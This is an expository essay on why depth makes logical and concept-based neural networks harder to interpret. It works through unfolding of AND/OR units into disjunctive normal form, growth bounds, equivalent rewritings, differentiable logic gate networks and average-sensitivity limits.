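# Why depth makes logical and concept-based networks harder to interpret

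## What does it mean to interpret a hidden unit in a logical or concept-based network?

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output by passing it through layers of units. The units between the input and the output are called hidden units. In most networks, a hidden unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. Training sets the weights, often millions of them, and inspecting them usually reveals very little about why the network gave a particular answer. Some researchers try to avoid this problem by building networks from units that a person can read from the start.

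In a logical network, each unit computes an AND, an OR or a NOT of units in the previous layer instead of a weighted sum, so the trained network amounts to one large formula. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts justified the first artificial neurons, in 1943, by their ability to model such networks. Concept-based networks use ordinary units for much of their computation but tie some of them to ideas that people already have. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) describes one such design, the concept bottleneck, in which one part of the network maps raw input such as pixels to human-labelled concepts such as *red* or *dog*, and another part uses those concepts to make the prediction.

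In both logical and concept-based networks, a person is supposed to be able to say what a hidden unit stands for. The question is how many layers deep this remains possible.

### Green balls and blue sticks

Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, introduce their version of a logical network with a toy problem. Objects arrive with yes-or-no properties: is it a ball, is it green, is it heavy? These are the input features. A *literal* is a feature or its negation, so "green" and "not green" are both literals. A first layer of units combines the features:

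- $u_1$ = green AND ball
- $u_2$ = yellow AND cup
- $u_3$ = blue AND stick

A unit in the second layer then combines units from the first:

- $y$ = $u_1$ OR $u_3$

Each of these units is a *concept*, which here means a property that an object has or lacks. Being green and being a ball are both necessary for $u_1$. Either $u_1$ or $u_3$ is sufficient for $y$, which does not depend on $u_2$. The network's *depth*, the number of layers of learned units including the output, is 2. The *fan-in* of a unit is the number of inputs it takes, and every unit above has a fan-in of 2. Some designs fix the fan-in. In the logic-gate networks that *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) describes, each node learns one of the 16 possible functions of two inputs. In the networks of Perreault and colleagues, training determines how many units of the previous layer each unit uses.

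Substituting the definitions of $u_1$ and $u_3$ into that of $y$ gives (green AND ball) OR (blue AND stick). This formula is an OR of ANDs of literals, a form called *disjunctive normal form*, or DNF. People like DNF because each AND reads as an if-then *rule*. Here, the rules are "if the object is green and a ball, then $y$" and "if the object is blue and a stick, then $y$", and $y$ is true when at least one rule is satisfied. Any logical formula has an equivalent in DNF, though the equivalent may be long.

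Gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot work with a hard AND because it needs small changes in the weights to cause small changes in the output. So during training, units take *graded truth values* between 0 and 1. An AND unit in the network of Perreault and colleagues gives every input a weight between −1 and 1. A positive weight $w$ is the estimated probability that the input is necessary, and a negative weight $-w$ means that $w$ is the estimated probability that the input's absence is necessary. An input with truth value $c$ contributes a factor of $1 - w(1 - c)$ if its weight is $w$, and $1 - wc$ if its weight is $-w$. The unit's value is the product of these factors and a bias, set to 1 here, that accounts for relevant facts missing from the features.

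A hidden unit might have weights of 0.80 for ball, −0.65 for green and 0.15 for heavy. A light red ball then scores 1 × 1 × 0.85 = 0.85, and a light green ball scores 1 × 0.35 × 0.85, or about 0.30. The unit's concept is probably some kind of ball, probably not green and conceivably heavy. Perreault and colleagues find such a unit hard to interpret, so they round the weights after training. Here the rounded weights are 1, −1 and 0, which leaves "a ball that is not green". With rounded weights, yes-or-no inputs and no missing facts, the product agrees exactly with ordinary logic. Unrounded weights make even a first-layer unit hard to interpret, so this problem is separate from depth. The argument about depth concerns the difficulty that remains when every unit is a clean AND or OR.

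### A definition, a set of inputs and a word

"The meaning of a unit" could be its definition, which is the formula for it written in terms of the input features. It could also be its *activation pattern*, the set of inputs on which the unit is on, or a human word or phrase that fits, such as "green ball". For $u_1$ the three match so closely that there is no need to distinguish them, but they soon stop matching for other units.

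Philosophers have long distinguished what a term means from what it applies to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* gives the example of "equilateral" and "equiangular", which differ in meaning but apply to exactly the same triangles. Two units in a logical network can likewise differ in meaning but activate for the same inputs. If every green toy in a box happens to be a ball, the units "green" and "green AND ball" activate for the same toys, so we can't tell them apart by testing them on that box. We could by testing them on a green stick, which would activate only "green".

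Perreault and colleagues found a better example in preliminary tests, where they trained networks to tell from a finished game of tic-tac-toe whether X had won. One network with perfect accuracy learned the three rows and three columns of Xs, as expected, but for each diagonal it learned an unexpected rule that X has won if there is no O on that diagonal. The rule is correct for finished games. Every row, every column and the other diagonal cross that diagonal, so O cannot have a line without a piece on it. Since the game is over, either X has a line or the board is full, and on a full board a diagonal without Os holds three Xs. The output unit is therefore on for the same finished boards as under the textbook rules, even though its definition is different.

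Inspecting a network's internals does not always settle which definition is right. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a study of whether explanations of networks are unique, enumerated formulas of depth 3 for XOR, the function that is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Four of the 56 formulas mapped validly onto the internals of the same small trained network.

The unit $y$ has a clear definition and a clear activation pattern, but English has no word for "green ball or blue stick". A unit can also be given a label that does not fit. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, examined the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of an ordinary image network trained to recognise scenes. For each unit, they marked the image regions where it was most active, roughly the top half per cent. They then searched for the formula over 1,105 labelled concepts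 whose regions best matched the marked ones. They scored each match by dividing the area the two sets of regions shared by the total area they covered. When the search could use only one concept, the best label for one unit was *bullring*, with a score of 0.05. When it could use ten, it returned a list of tennis courts, baseball fields, pitches and similar places, with football fields excluded, and the score rose to 0.17. The unit was responding to sports fields. Another unit was labelled *cradle OR autobus OR fire escape* because all three have vertical rails and the data set had no label for vertical rails.

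Cases like the rails were fairly common. Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 units by hand and judged that 69% had learned some meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% fired for at least some unrelated ones. Of the 88 meaningful units, 28 responded to a coherent visual idea even though the words describing it do not obviously belong together.

These formulas roughly describe a unit's activation pattern using concepts from outside the network, but they don't define the unit. Even with ten concepts, the average score was only about 0.10. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) showed how to find the optimal formula and found that the usual search had missed it in 10–40% of cases involving overlapping concepts. Defining the "bullring" unit in terms of its inputs would mean writing out a calculation over pixels through many layers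 of weights, which Mu and Andreas do not try to do.

A logical network shows how each hidden unit is defined, but the unit still needs a description in terms people understand. Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, a mathematical account of model structure. A diagram can show exactly how the neurons connect while the individual neurons mean nothing to us, so anyone who wants an interpretation must supply it separately. That interpretation also needs checking. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that labels based on structure alone may not reflect what a component does, so two components with identical behaviour can get different explanations merely because they look different on the diagram.

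### The claim about depth

Perreault and colleagues make their claim while explaining why they keep their own network shallow. They define interpretability as the ability to give something's meaning in terms people understand, and they hold that an AND or OR unit is interpretable if its inputs are. First-layer units are easy to interpret because the features define them directly, and features usually mean something to the people who chose them. Later units combine earlier concepts, and the paper describes their definitions as "increasingly harder to interpret" because, in terms of the features, the definitions are more indirect and the activation patterns are much more complex.

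Half of the claim is about definitions and half is about activation patterns. It omits names for the hidden units, which matters because a good name for $u_1$ would let someone read $y$ without looking at the features.

The claim is also in some tension with the criterion that precedes it. If a unit is interpretable whenever its inputs are, then the first layer is interpretable, therefore the second is, and so on through any number of layers. The claim makes sense only if interpretability comes in degrees and some of it is lost at each layer, which is presumably what "increasingly" means. The paper doesn't specify how much is lost or whether the loss is unavoidable.

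The paper does not test the claim either. It treats depth as a design consideration and settles on two fully connected layers, noting separately that deep logical networks are hard to train because the training signal fades on its way back through the layers. Its ablations, experiments that change one ingredient at a time, cover the method for rounding weights and a trick for restarting dead rules, but not the number of layers. The comparison with the Rule-based Representation Learner, an earlier AND/OR network, also does not isolate depth. On tic-tac-toe, the earlier network needed 314 rules on average and the new one needed 8, but the earlier network had only one logical layer there. Perreault and colleagues suspect the extra rules come from its output layer, which adds up weighted rules instead of combining them with OR.

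Other work on logical networks treats depth as harmless to interpretability. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) describes current logic-gate networks, including deep ones, as models whose decisions people can interpret directly. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Tabular Regression* (2025) states that each unit in the last hidden layer still represents a logical rule. This is true, and would be true of a unit ten layers in, but it doesn't mean that anyone could read the rule.

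### Clear parts, unclear whole

Lipton (2016) had such disagreements in mind when he complained, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, that papers call models interpretable without fixing a definition. He separated several senses of transparency, two of which bear on depth. A model is *simulatable* if a person can contemplate all of it at once, which in practice means using the input and parameters to step through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time. A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by this distinction, and caps the depth of decision trees to keep them simulatable. However, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) argue in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* that existing definitions of interpretability give designers no general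 guidance on how to build an interpretable model.

Even a very small network can be plain in its parts and puzzling as a whole. Take three features and two layers:

- $p$ = green OR ball
- $q$ = heavy OR NOT green
- $r$ = $p$ AND $q$

Each of the three lines is clear on its own, but none of them shows what $r$ detects. If the object is green, $p$ is always on, and $q$ is on only if the object is heavy. If the object is not green, $q$ is always on, and $p$ is on only if the object is a ball. So $r$ checks green objects for weight and all other objects for shape. This switch comes from how the lines combine. It is easy to see when the same function is written in DNF, as (green AND heavy) OR (NOT green AND ball).

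Gauderis and colleagues argue that one can know everything about a neural network's low-level components and still not understand its overall behaviour. They also observe that one can often rewrite a computation to use fewer or more layers, which makes depth a choice of implementation. On that view, the trouble with $r$ comes from how the function is written, and writing the same function differently may fix it. It is unclear whether this is practical for larger functions.

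With three features, a reader can also try all eight combinations, but this soon becomes impractical as the number of features grows. For a census data set on income, the Rule-based Representation Learner in the comparison by Perreault and colleagues had two logical layers of 4,096 units each. Each unit is an AND or an OR, like $p$ and $r$, but there are too many for anyone to hold the whole network in mind.

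Much of that difficulty comes from size rather than depth, though. Lipton made the point about rule-based models generally, noting that unwieldy rule lists and deep decision trees can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A two-layer network with several thousand rules fails the test of simulatability just as a deep one does. Lipton also allowed for two versions of the test, one based on the total size of the model and one on the work needed for a single prediction. A long rule list does better on the second, at least when the answer is yes, because one satisfied rule is enough to establish it. To show that depth itself makes a network harder to interpret, one has to identify a difficulty beyond the number of units.

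The difficulty most likely lies in decomposability, which is harder to judge in a deep network than in a shallow one. Lipton requires each input to make sense on its own. The inputs to $r$ are $p$, "green or a ball", and $q$, "heavy or not green". The first is a tolerable description of a kind of object, but the second is already awkward. A reader who has good names for both can understand $r$ in one step. Otherwise, the reader understands the AND but not what it joins, and has to replace $p$ and $q$ with their definitions, repeating this in a deeper network until only features are left.

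## How does a unit's definition grow as layers are added?

*Unfolding* is the name for this repeated replacement of units by their definitions. A small network with six yes-or-no features, $a$ to $f$, shows what happens to a unit in the third layer. The first layer has four units:

- $u_1$ = $a$ AND $b$
- $u_2$ = $c$ AND NOT $d$
- $u_3$ = NOT $a$ AND $e$
- $u_4$ = $d$ AND $f$

The second layer has two units, and the third has one:

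- $v_1$ = $u_1$ OR $u_2$
- $v_2$ = $u_3$ OR $u_4$
- $w$ = $v_1$ AND $v_2$

Every line is as simple as "green AND ball". Replacing $v_1$ and $v_2$ in the last line gives $w$ = ($u_1$ OR $u_2$) AND ($u_3$ OR $u_4$), and replacing the first-layer units gives

$w$ = (($a$ AND $b$) OR ($c$ AND NOT $d$)) AND ((NOT $a$ AND $e$) OR ($d$ AND $f$)).

This is a complete definition in terms of the features, but the ORs sit inside an AND, so it isn't yet a list of rules. To get DNF we multiply it out, just as $(p + q)(r + s)$ multiplies out into four products in school algebra. The four terms are:

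- $u_1$ AND $u_3$ = $a$ AND $b$ AND NOT $a$ AND $e$
- $u_1$ AND $u_4$ = $a$ AND $b$ AND $d$ AND $f$
- $u_2$ AND $u_3$ = $c$ AND NOT $d$ AND NOT $a$ AND $e$
- $u_2$ AND $u_4$ = $c$ AND NOT $d$ AND $d$ AND $f$

The first term needs $a$ to be both on and off, and the last needs the same of $d$. No input can satisfy either, so we can drop them:

$w$ = ($a$ AND $b$ AND $d$ AND $f$) OR (NOT $a$ AND $c$ AND NOT $d$ AND $e$).

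In $w$, the features $a$ and $d$ must agree, because one rule requires both to be on and the other requires both to be off. No rule in $v_1$ or $v_2$ contains both features. The requirement appears only because two of the four combinations are contradictory. Even a reader who knew exactly what $v_1$ and $v_2$ stood for would have to do the algebra to find it, so good names for them would not be enough.

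### The growth law

The definition of $w$ had eight literals before we multiplied it out, two for each first-layer unit. Suppose that every unit has fan-in $k$ and that no two units share an input, so that the units below the top one form a tree. Each layer then multiplies the number of literals by $k$, so a unit in layer $L$ unfolds to $k^L$ literals. For $w$ this gives $2^3 = 8$, with $a$ and $d$ each appearing twice.

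The DNF can grow much faster. Suppose each of a unit's $k$ inputs has a DNF of $t$ terms. An OR unit just pools them, which makes $kt$ terms. An AND unit needs one term from each input, in every possible combination, which makes $t^k$. For alternating AND and OR layers with a fan-in of 3, where every literal comes from a different feature, the numbers are:

| Layer | Type of unit | Units in the tree | Literals when unfolded | Terms in the DNF | Literals per term |
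|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AND | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | OR | 4 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | AND | 13 | 27 | 27 | 9 |
| 4 | OR | 40 | 81 | 81 | 9 |
| 5 | AND | 121 | 243 | 531,441 | 27 |

At layer 5, the number of terms in the DNF jumps to $81^3 = 531{,}441$. The nested definition would still fit on a page, but reading the DNF at one term per second would take about six days. With a seventh layer, the DNF would have about $4 \times 10^{18}$ terms.

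In this case, no equivalent DNF has fewer than 531,441 terms. For each term, there is an input where only that term's literals are true. If a single rule covered two of these inputs, it would also cover an input where only the literals common to both terms are true, but the unit is off there. Each term therefore needs its own rule.

How much a unit's definition grows depends on the number of layers and on whether they alternate between AND and OR. Perreault and colleagues point out that a single AND unit can represent any finite combination of AND units, so a stack of ten AND layers still unfolds to one rule, however long. The number of rules explodes when AND units are placed above OR units.

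It is also a strong assumption that every literal comes from a different feature, since the layer-5 unit would need 243 features, more than many data tables have. When features repeat, some terms contradict themselves and others duplicate each other, and with $n$ features no unit at any depth needs more than $2^n$ terms. Sometimes nearly everything cancels. If we add a unit $v_3$ = $u_1$ OR $u_4$ to the small network and define $x$ = $v_1$ AND $v_3$, unfolding $x$ gives eight literals again. But $x$ is on if $u_1$ is on or if $u_2$ and $u_4$ are both on, and $u_2$ and $u_4$ can't both be on because one requires $d$ and the other requires NOT $d$. So $x$ is $a$ AND $b$, the same concept as $u_1$ two layers earlier.

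The growth law therefore gives only an upper limit on how long a unit's definition can be with a given number of layers, and the definition may be far shorter. Finding its actual length requires simplifying it. The law still helps clarify the remark by Perreault and colleagues that later definitions are more indirect.

### Why the network stays small

The unit $x$ uses $u_1$ twice, once through $v_1$ and once through $v_3$. The network defines $u_1$ in only one line, but the unfolded definition of $x$ contains "$a$ AND $b$" in two places. Real networks routinely share units like this, and the duplication compounds from layer to layer.

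A network with ten layers of 100 units, each with a fan-in of 3, has 1,000 units and 3,000 connections, so it can be printed as 1,000 short lines. The definition of a single unit in the last layer has $3^{10}$, or 59,049, literals when written out in terms of the network's inputs. An eleventh layer would add 100 lines to the printout and triple the length of a last-layer unit's definition.

Computer programs can use the short version of a definition without unfolding it. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) describes a method that translates each gate in a logic gate network separately into logical constraints. For a gate $g$ = $p$ AND $q$, the constraints would be that $g$ implies $p$, that $g$ implies $q$, and that $p$ and $q$ together imply $g$. A SAT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints, can then check whether the network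 has a property such as robustness to small changes in the input. Because the definitions are not unfolded, the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of gates.

The short version helps a reader less than it helps a solver, which can treat $g$ as an arbitrary symbol. The reader needs either a good name for $g$ or its unfolded definition.

### One function, many readings

Even a short definition may have several equally correct versions. *De Morgan's laws* state that NOT ($p$ AND $q$) equals (NOT $p$) OR (NOT $q$), and that NOT ($p$ OR $q$) equals (NOT $p$) AND (NOT $q$). We can use them to replace $u_1$ by its opposite:

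- $u_1'$ = NOT $a$ OR NOT $b$
- $v_1$ = NOT $u_1'$ OR $u_2$

The AND unit that detected that $a$ and $b$ were both present is now an OR unit that detects that at least one is missing, but $v_1$ and $w$ are unchanged. To convert a unit this way in the networks of Perreault and colleagues, we flip the signs of the weights into and out of it and take the complement of its bias. We can convert or leave alone each of the small network's six hidden units, so there are $2^6 = 64$ networks of the same shape that all compute $w$.

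Someone who understands $u_1$ probably also understands its opposite, $u_1'$, because the two carry the same information. Opposites are harder to recognise in higher layers, where concepts and opposites mix. If we flip $v_1$ as well, it becomes $v_1'$ = $u_1'$ AND NOT $u_2$, or "$a$ or $b$ is missing, and either $c$ is missing or $d$ is present". Few people would recognise this as the opposite of "$a$ and $b$, or $c$ without $d$".

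The same freedom can hinder training. In *Neural Logic Rule Layers*, Reimann and Schwung (2019) built networks from AND units and allowed negation both at a unit's output and at the inputs of the next layer. They noticed that the two negations could change together without affecting the result, and that training could cycle. They removed the output negation and compared the two versions on ten simple logical and arithmetic functions of two inputs. The version without it was more accurate at eight of the ten network sizes, with 94% accuracy against 69% at one of the largest.

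De Morgan's laws don't change the wiring, but *distributivity*, the rule we used to multiply out $w$, replaces the hidden concepts altogether. The final formula for $w$ describes a network with two hidden units of fan-in 4 and an OR on top, without $u_1$ to $u_4$, $v_1$ or $v_2$. We could also write $w$ as an AND of six ORs: (NOT $a$ OR $b$), (NOT $a$ OR $d$), (NOT $a$ OR $f$), ($a$ OR $c$), ($a$ OR NOT $d$) and ($a$ OR $e$). Here $a$ acts as a switch: if it is on, $b$, $d$ and $f$ must be on, and if it is off, $c$ and $e$ must be on and $d$ must be off. But $d$ would work equally well as the switch, and there is no reason in the formula to prefer one over the other.

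Distributivity fails with graded truth values. Suppose $p$, $q$ and $r$ are all 0.5, and use the product for AND, as Perreault and colleagues do. Then $q$ OR $r$ is 0.75, so $p$ AND ($q$ OR $r$) is 0.375. The multiplied-out form, ($p$ AND $q$) OR ($p$ AND $r$), comes to about 0.44 because $p$ counts twice. De Morgan's laws still hold for graded values, but in general we can only multiply out a network into rules once its values are plain yes or no.

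Perreault and colleagues think that so many equivalent versions make a logical network very difficult to interpret without expert knowledge. They also see an advantage, since one could train a deep network with whatever type of unit is convenient and let experts choose the best interpretation afterwards. This might work for a few dozen units, but an expert can't go through the alternatives for thousands of units one by one, and the choice for one unit affects how to interpret all the units above it.

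### When every unit is a logic gate

Differentiable logic gate networks are the clearest case of a network that is hard to read as a whole even though each of its parts is readable. Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022) introduced them in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*. They chose logic gates for speed, because computer chips already consist of them, and their networks could classify over a million handwritten digits per second on one processor core.

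Each gate takes two inputs from the previous layer, chosen at random and then fixed. Two yes-or-no inputs have four combinations, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible functions. During training, each gate assigns a probability to each function and outputs the weighted average of their graded versions, such as $pq$ for AND and $p + q - 2pq$ for XOR, where $p$ and $q$ are the inputs. After training, each gate keeps only its most probable function. The last layer has a group of gates for each class, and the network picks the class with the most gates on.

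Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, sort the 16 functions a two-input gate can compute into four kinds of AND, four kinds of OR, two kinds of XOR, four pass-throughs that copy or negate one input, and two constants. They also show that rounding a gate to its most probable function can pick the wrong one. A gate with probability 0.4 on "copy $p$", 0.3 on "copy $q$" and 0.3 on "$p$ OR $q$" behaves most like an OR, but rounding turns it into "copy $p$". After rounding, though, it is clear what each gate does.

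Rüttgers and colleagues also note that the negation of each of the 16 functions is itself one of the 16. We can therefore replace any hidden gate with its negation and adjust the gates above it without changing the network's output, as in De Morgan's laws, so comparing gates one by one can be misleading. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, measure how different two small trees of gates are by counting the truth-table entries in which corresponding gates differ. The average was 1.86 in their widest ordinary network, and their own method raised it to 4.89 at the same width. But replacing one gate with its negation changes four entries, and adjusting an AND gate above it changes two more, so two trees with the same inputs could compute the same function and still score 6.

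The growth law applies with $k = 2$, so a gate depends on at most two features in the first layer, four in the second, and $2^L$ in layer $L$. XOR gates make the unfolded definition longer still. Written with AND, OR and NOT, $p$ XOR $q$ is ($p$ AND NOT $q$) OR (NOT $p$ AND $q$), which uses each input twice, so a layer of XOR gates multiplies the length by four instead of two.

### How deep current networks are

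The 2022 networks had four to eight layers and up to 5.12 million gates. The largest scored 62% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2024) reports a score of 86% for a network with 61 million gates and 23 layers, 15 of them learned and the rest fixed ORs. Rüttgers and colleagues trained networks of up to 80 layers. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (An, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports networks with 150 layers and 1.8 million gates, and with 80 layers and 10.24 million gates.

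At these depths the bound of $2^L$ is of little use. An and colleagues turn each colour value of a CIFAR-10 image into 15 yes-or-no features, or 46,080 per image. Since $2^{16}$ is 65,536, the bound allows a gate in layer 16 to depend on all of them.

So far, adding layers has improved these networks' accuracy fairly little. The 2024 network did improve, from 81% with seven learned layers to 85% with 15. But *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026), which trains the wiring as well as the gates in networks of up to ten layers, reports that width had a much larger effect than depth. Park and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off or fell slightly as they added layers. In An and colleagues' experiments, networks with ordinary random wiring scored 51% on CIFAR-10 with four layers and 48% with 150.

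An and colleagues attributed part of the difficulty of training deep networks to outputs sharing the same early gates. In a randomly wired network of 100 layers, the early gates feed into nearly the whole output layer, so the training signals from different outputs fade or cancel out before reaching those gates. Their remedy, which also limits how fast definitions grow, gives each gate one input from the gate directly below it and the other straight from the features. A gate in layer $L$ then depends on at most $L + 1$ features, so at layer 150 the limit is 151 instead of $2^{150}$. With this wiring, accuracy rose from 54% at four layers to 56.5% at 150.

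This design is meant to make deep networks trainable, but it also makes them easier to read. If the gates in such a chain are all ANDs and ORs, one can read it from the top as a checklist. An AND with feature $p$ means "if $p$ is off, the answer is no; otherwise go down one gate", and an OR means "if $p$ is on, the answer is yes; otherwise go down one gate". Definitions therefore explode in size when more than one input of a unit is itself deep, not because of depth alone.

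The chains also produce shorter definitions than their depth suggests. In a trained network of 100 layers, An and colleagues found that 88.4% of the gates copied the value from the gate below, while 11.4% combined it with a feature. On average, then, only about 11 gates in a chain of 100 combine the value with a feature, and a definition with a dozen literals is quite manageable. However, the network has 12,000 such chains, 1,200 for each class, and a typical literal would be something like "the red value of this pixel is above 7/16". Someone could read every definition and still have little idea what makes the network classify a picture as a frog.

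### Attempts to read them

In 2022, Petersen and colleagues counted the types of gate in each layer of a network with four layers of 12,000 gates. ANDs, ORs and their negations were common in the first layer, pass-through gates in the second and third, and XOR and its negation in the last. A pass-through gate outputs one of its inputs unchanged, so many definitions are shorter than the number of layers would suggest. But counting gate types can't show what any particular gate detects.

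*Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Time-Series Classification* (2025) presents two small trained networks as complete diagrams, from features through thresholds and gates to the final count of rules. One of them used eight of the 25 available summary features and had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on each class) of 99.8%. A reader can follow every path in such a diagram, mostly because so few features and gates remain.

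*Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (2025) offers a harder test because we know the right answer in advance. Its network perfectly learned the rules of the Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead and its next state depends on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. Of the network's 3,199 gates, 336 did something other than pass a value on, and the paper includes a drawing of the circuit.

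The rule is that a cell is alive in the next step if it has exactly three live neighbours, or if it is alive now and has exactly two. Written directly in DNF, it takes 84 terms, 56 for the ways to choose three neighbours out of eight and 28 for the ways to choose two. The English version is much shorter because English has number words, while a logic gate has no symbol for "exactly three". Someone who didn't already know the rule would have to notice that parts of the circuit were counting, which they couldn't see from any single one of the 336 gates.

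## Why is it harder to describe which inputs switch a deeper unit on?

Perreault and colleagues object to the length of unit definitions in deep logical networks. They also think that a unit's activation pattern, the set of inputs on which it is on, becomes much more complex in later layers. A longer definition doesn't always mean a more complex activation pattern. The unit $x$ above unfolded to eight literals, but it was on for exactly the same inputs as the first-layer unit $u_1$. To see how depth affects activation patterns, we have to count inputs instead of literals.

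### Blocks of inputs

The network with features $a$ to $f$ has $2^6 = 64$ possible inputs. An AND of $k$ literals over $n$ features fixes $k$ of them and leaves the rest free, so it is on for $2^{n-k}$ inputs. We call this set of inputs a *block*. For $u_1$, which needs $a$ and $b$, the block has $2^4 = 16$ inputs. A block is easy to describe because listing its $k$ literals is enough. It is also in one piece, meaning we can get from any input in it to any other by changing one free feature at a time without turning the unit off.

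An OR of ANDs is on for a union of blocks. The unit $v_1$ = $u_1$ OR $u_2$ covers two blocks of 16 inputs each. The blocks share the four inputs where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are on and $d$ is off, so $v_1$ is on for 16 + 16 − 4 = 28 inputs. The same count gives 28 for $v_2$.

The AND in the third layer keeps only the eight inputs that lie in both unions. They form two blocks of four, one for each rule of $w$. In the first block, $a$, $b$, $d$ and $f$ are on, and in the second, $c$ and $e$ are on and $a$ and $d$ are off. So $w$ is on for fewer inputs than any unit below it, but the two blocks are disconnected. They differ in both $a$ and $d$, so any route between them that changes one feature at a time passes through an input where $w$ is off.

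This matters when we investigate a unit by experiment. Suppose we start with all six features on, which switches $w$ on, and then turn off one feature at a time. Turning off $a$, $b$, $d$ or $f$ switches $w$ off, and turning off $c$ or $e$ has no effect. We would conclude that $w$ detects "$a$, $b$, $d$ and $f$", and miss half of the inputs that switch it on. The same experiment on $u_1$ gives the right answer starting from any input that switches $u_1$ on.

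Testing one feature at a time can fail even in the second layer. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are on and $d$ is off, both rules of $v_1$ are satisfied, so changing any single feature leaves $v_1$ on. Testing only this input would therefore suggest that none of the features matter.

Each term of a DNF is one block, so the growth law for terms also limits the number of blocks. In the network with a fan-in of 3 and no repeated features, the layer-5 unit needs 531,441 blocks. But a pattern made of many blocks can still be easy to describe, such as "exactly three live neighbours" in the Game of Life.

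### Counting the changes that matter

Complexity theorists measure how jagged an activation pattern is by counting the features that would each change the unit's output if flipped alone. This count is the unit's *sensitivity* at a given input. Its *average sensitivity* is the average of this count over all inputs, as defined in *A Counterexample to the Generalized Linial-Nisan Conjecture* (2011).

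The unit $u_1$ is on for 16 inputs, and flipping either $a$ or $b$ switches it off. Another 32 inputs lack just one of the two features, so flipping that feature switches the unit on. The remaining 16 lack both, so no single flip changes the unit's output. The average number of flips that change the output is therefore (16 × 2 + 32 × 1) / 64 = 1.0. The same calculation gives 1.5 for $v_1$ and 1.0 for $w$. By this measure, the third-layer unit $w$ is no more complex than the first-layer unit $u_1$.

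*Parity*, the function that is on when an odd number of features are on, has the highest possible value, $n$, because flipping any feature always changes its output. With six features, parity is on for 32 inputs. No two of these inputs differ in only one feature, so its DNF needs 32 rules of six literals each.

There is a well-known limit on how close a network of ANDs and ORs can get to this. *An average-case depth hierarchy theorem for Boolean circuits* (2015), which uses the name "total influence" for the same quantity, credits the fundamental results to Linial, Mansour and Nisan in 1993 and Boppana in 1997. They apply to circuits whose AND and OR units can have any fan-in, with negation only at the features. In Boppana's version, a circuit of depth $d$ with $s$ units has an average sensitivity of at most the order of

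$$(\log s)^{d-1}.$$

For 1,000 units, $\log_2 s$ is about 10. Ignoring constant factors, the ceiling is 10 at depth 2, 100 at depth 3 and 1,000 at depth 4. Each extra layer multiplies the ceiling by 10, whereas doubling the number of units in a depth-2 circuit raises it only from 10 to 11.

Rossman (2015) notes in *The Average Sensitivity of Bounded-Depth Formulas* that the bound is tight up to constants, because circuits for parity reach it. He also proves a smaller upper bound for formulas, in which each unit feeds only one other, as in an unfolded definition. At depth $d$ this bound is of the order of $(\log s/(d-1))^{d-1}$, which for 1,000 units at depth 4 is about 37, compared with about 1,000 for circuits. Some of the complexity possible in a deep network therefore comes from reusing units, which is also why unfolded definitions are so much longer than the network.

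The bound doesn't cover the XOR gates in logic gate networks. If two units have no features in common, the average sensitivity of their XOR is the sum of their average sensitivities, because changing either unit's output always changes the XOR. With a fan-in of 2, $L$ layers of XOR gates can reach an average sensitivity of $2^L$ using fewer than $2^L$ gates.

### Depth permits complexity without forcing it

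These are all upper limits. How close a deep unit comes to them depends on what it computes, and the unit with 531,441 rules is far below them. The figures below are for the same alternating network, with a fan-in of 3 and a different feature for every literal. The last column is also an average number of flips, but only over the inputs that switch the unit on.

| Layer | Type of unit | Terms in the DNF | Share of inputs that switch it on | Average sensitivity | Flips that switch it off, when on |
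|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AND | 1 | 12.5% | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| 2 | OR | 3 | 33.0% | 1.72 | 2.6 |
| 3 | AND | 27 | 3.6% | 0.56 | 7.8 |
| 4 | OR | 81 | 10.4% | 1.57 | 7.5 |
| 5 | AND | 531,441 | 0.11% | 0.05 | 22.6 |

Average sensitivity rises and falls with the type of unit and is lowest in layer 5. The unit there is off for nearly all inputs, and for most of those, changing a single feature would not switch it on. When it is on, however, changing any one of about 23 features would switch it off, compared with three in the first layer. The small network shows the same pattern, with corresponding figures of 2 for $u_1$, about 1.7 for $v_1$ and 4 for $w$.

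Average sensitivity is therefore better at showing that a pattern is complicated than at showing that it is simple. One reason is a fact that Rossman uses in his proof. A decision tree finds a unit's value by checking one feature at a time, and its depth is the largest number of checks it may need. A unit's average sensitivity is never more than the depth of its shallowest decision tree. If the average sensitivity is 20, any decision tree for the unit must check at least 20 features for some inputs. However, a low average sensitivity does not guarantee a shallow tree. For $w$, the average is 1.0, but the shallowest tree, which starts with $a$, needs up to four checks. For the layer-5 unit, the average is 0.05, but any tree must check all 243 features for some inputs.

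A first-layer AND always switches on for a single block of inputs. A unit in a deeper layer can have a much more complex pattern, but it doesn't have to. This claim about depth also assumes that the number of units stays roughly constant, because a two-layer network with enough rules can produce any pattern, including parity.

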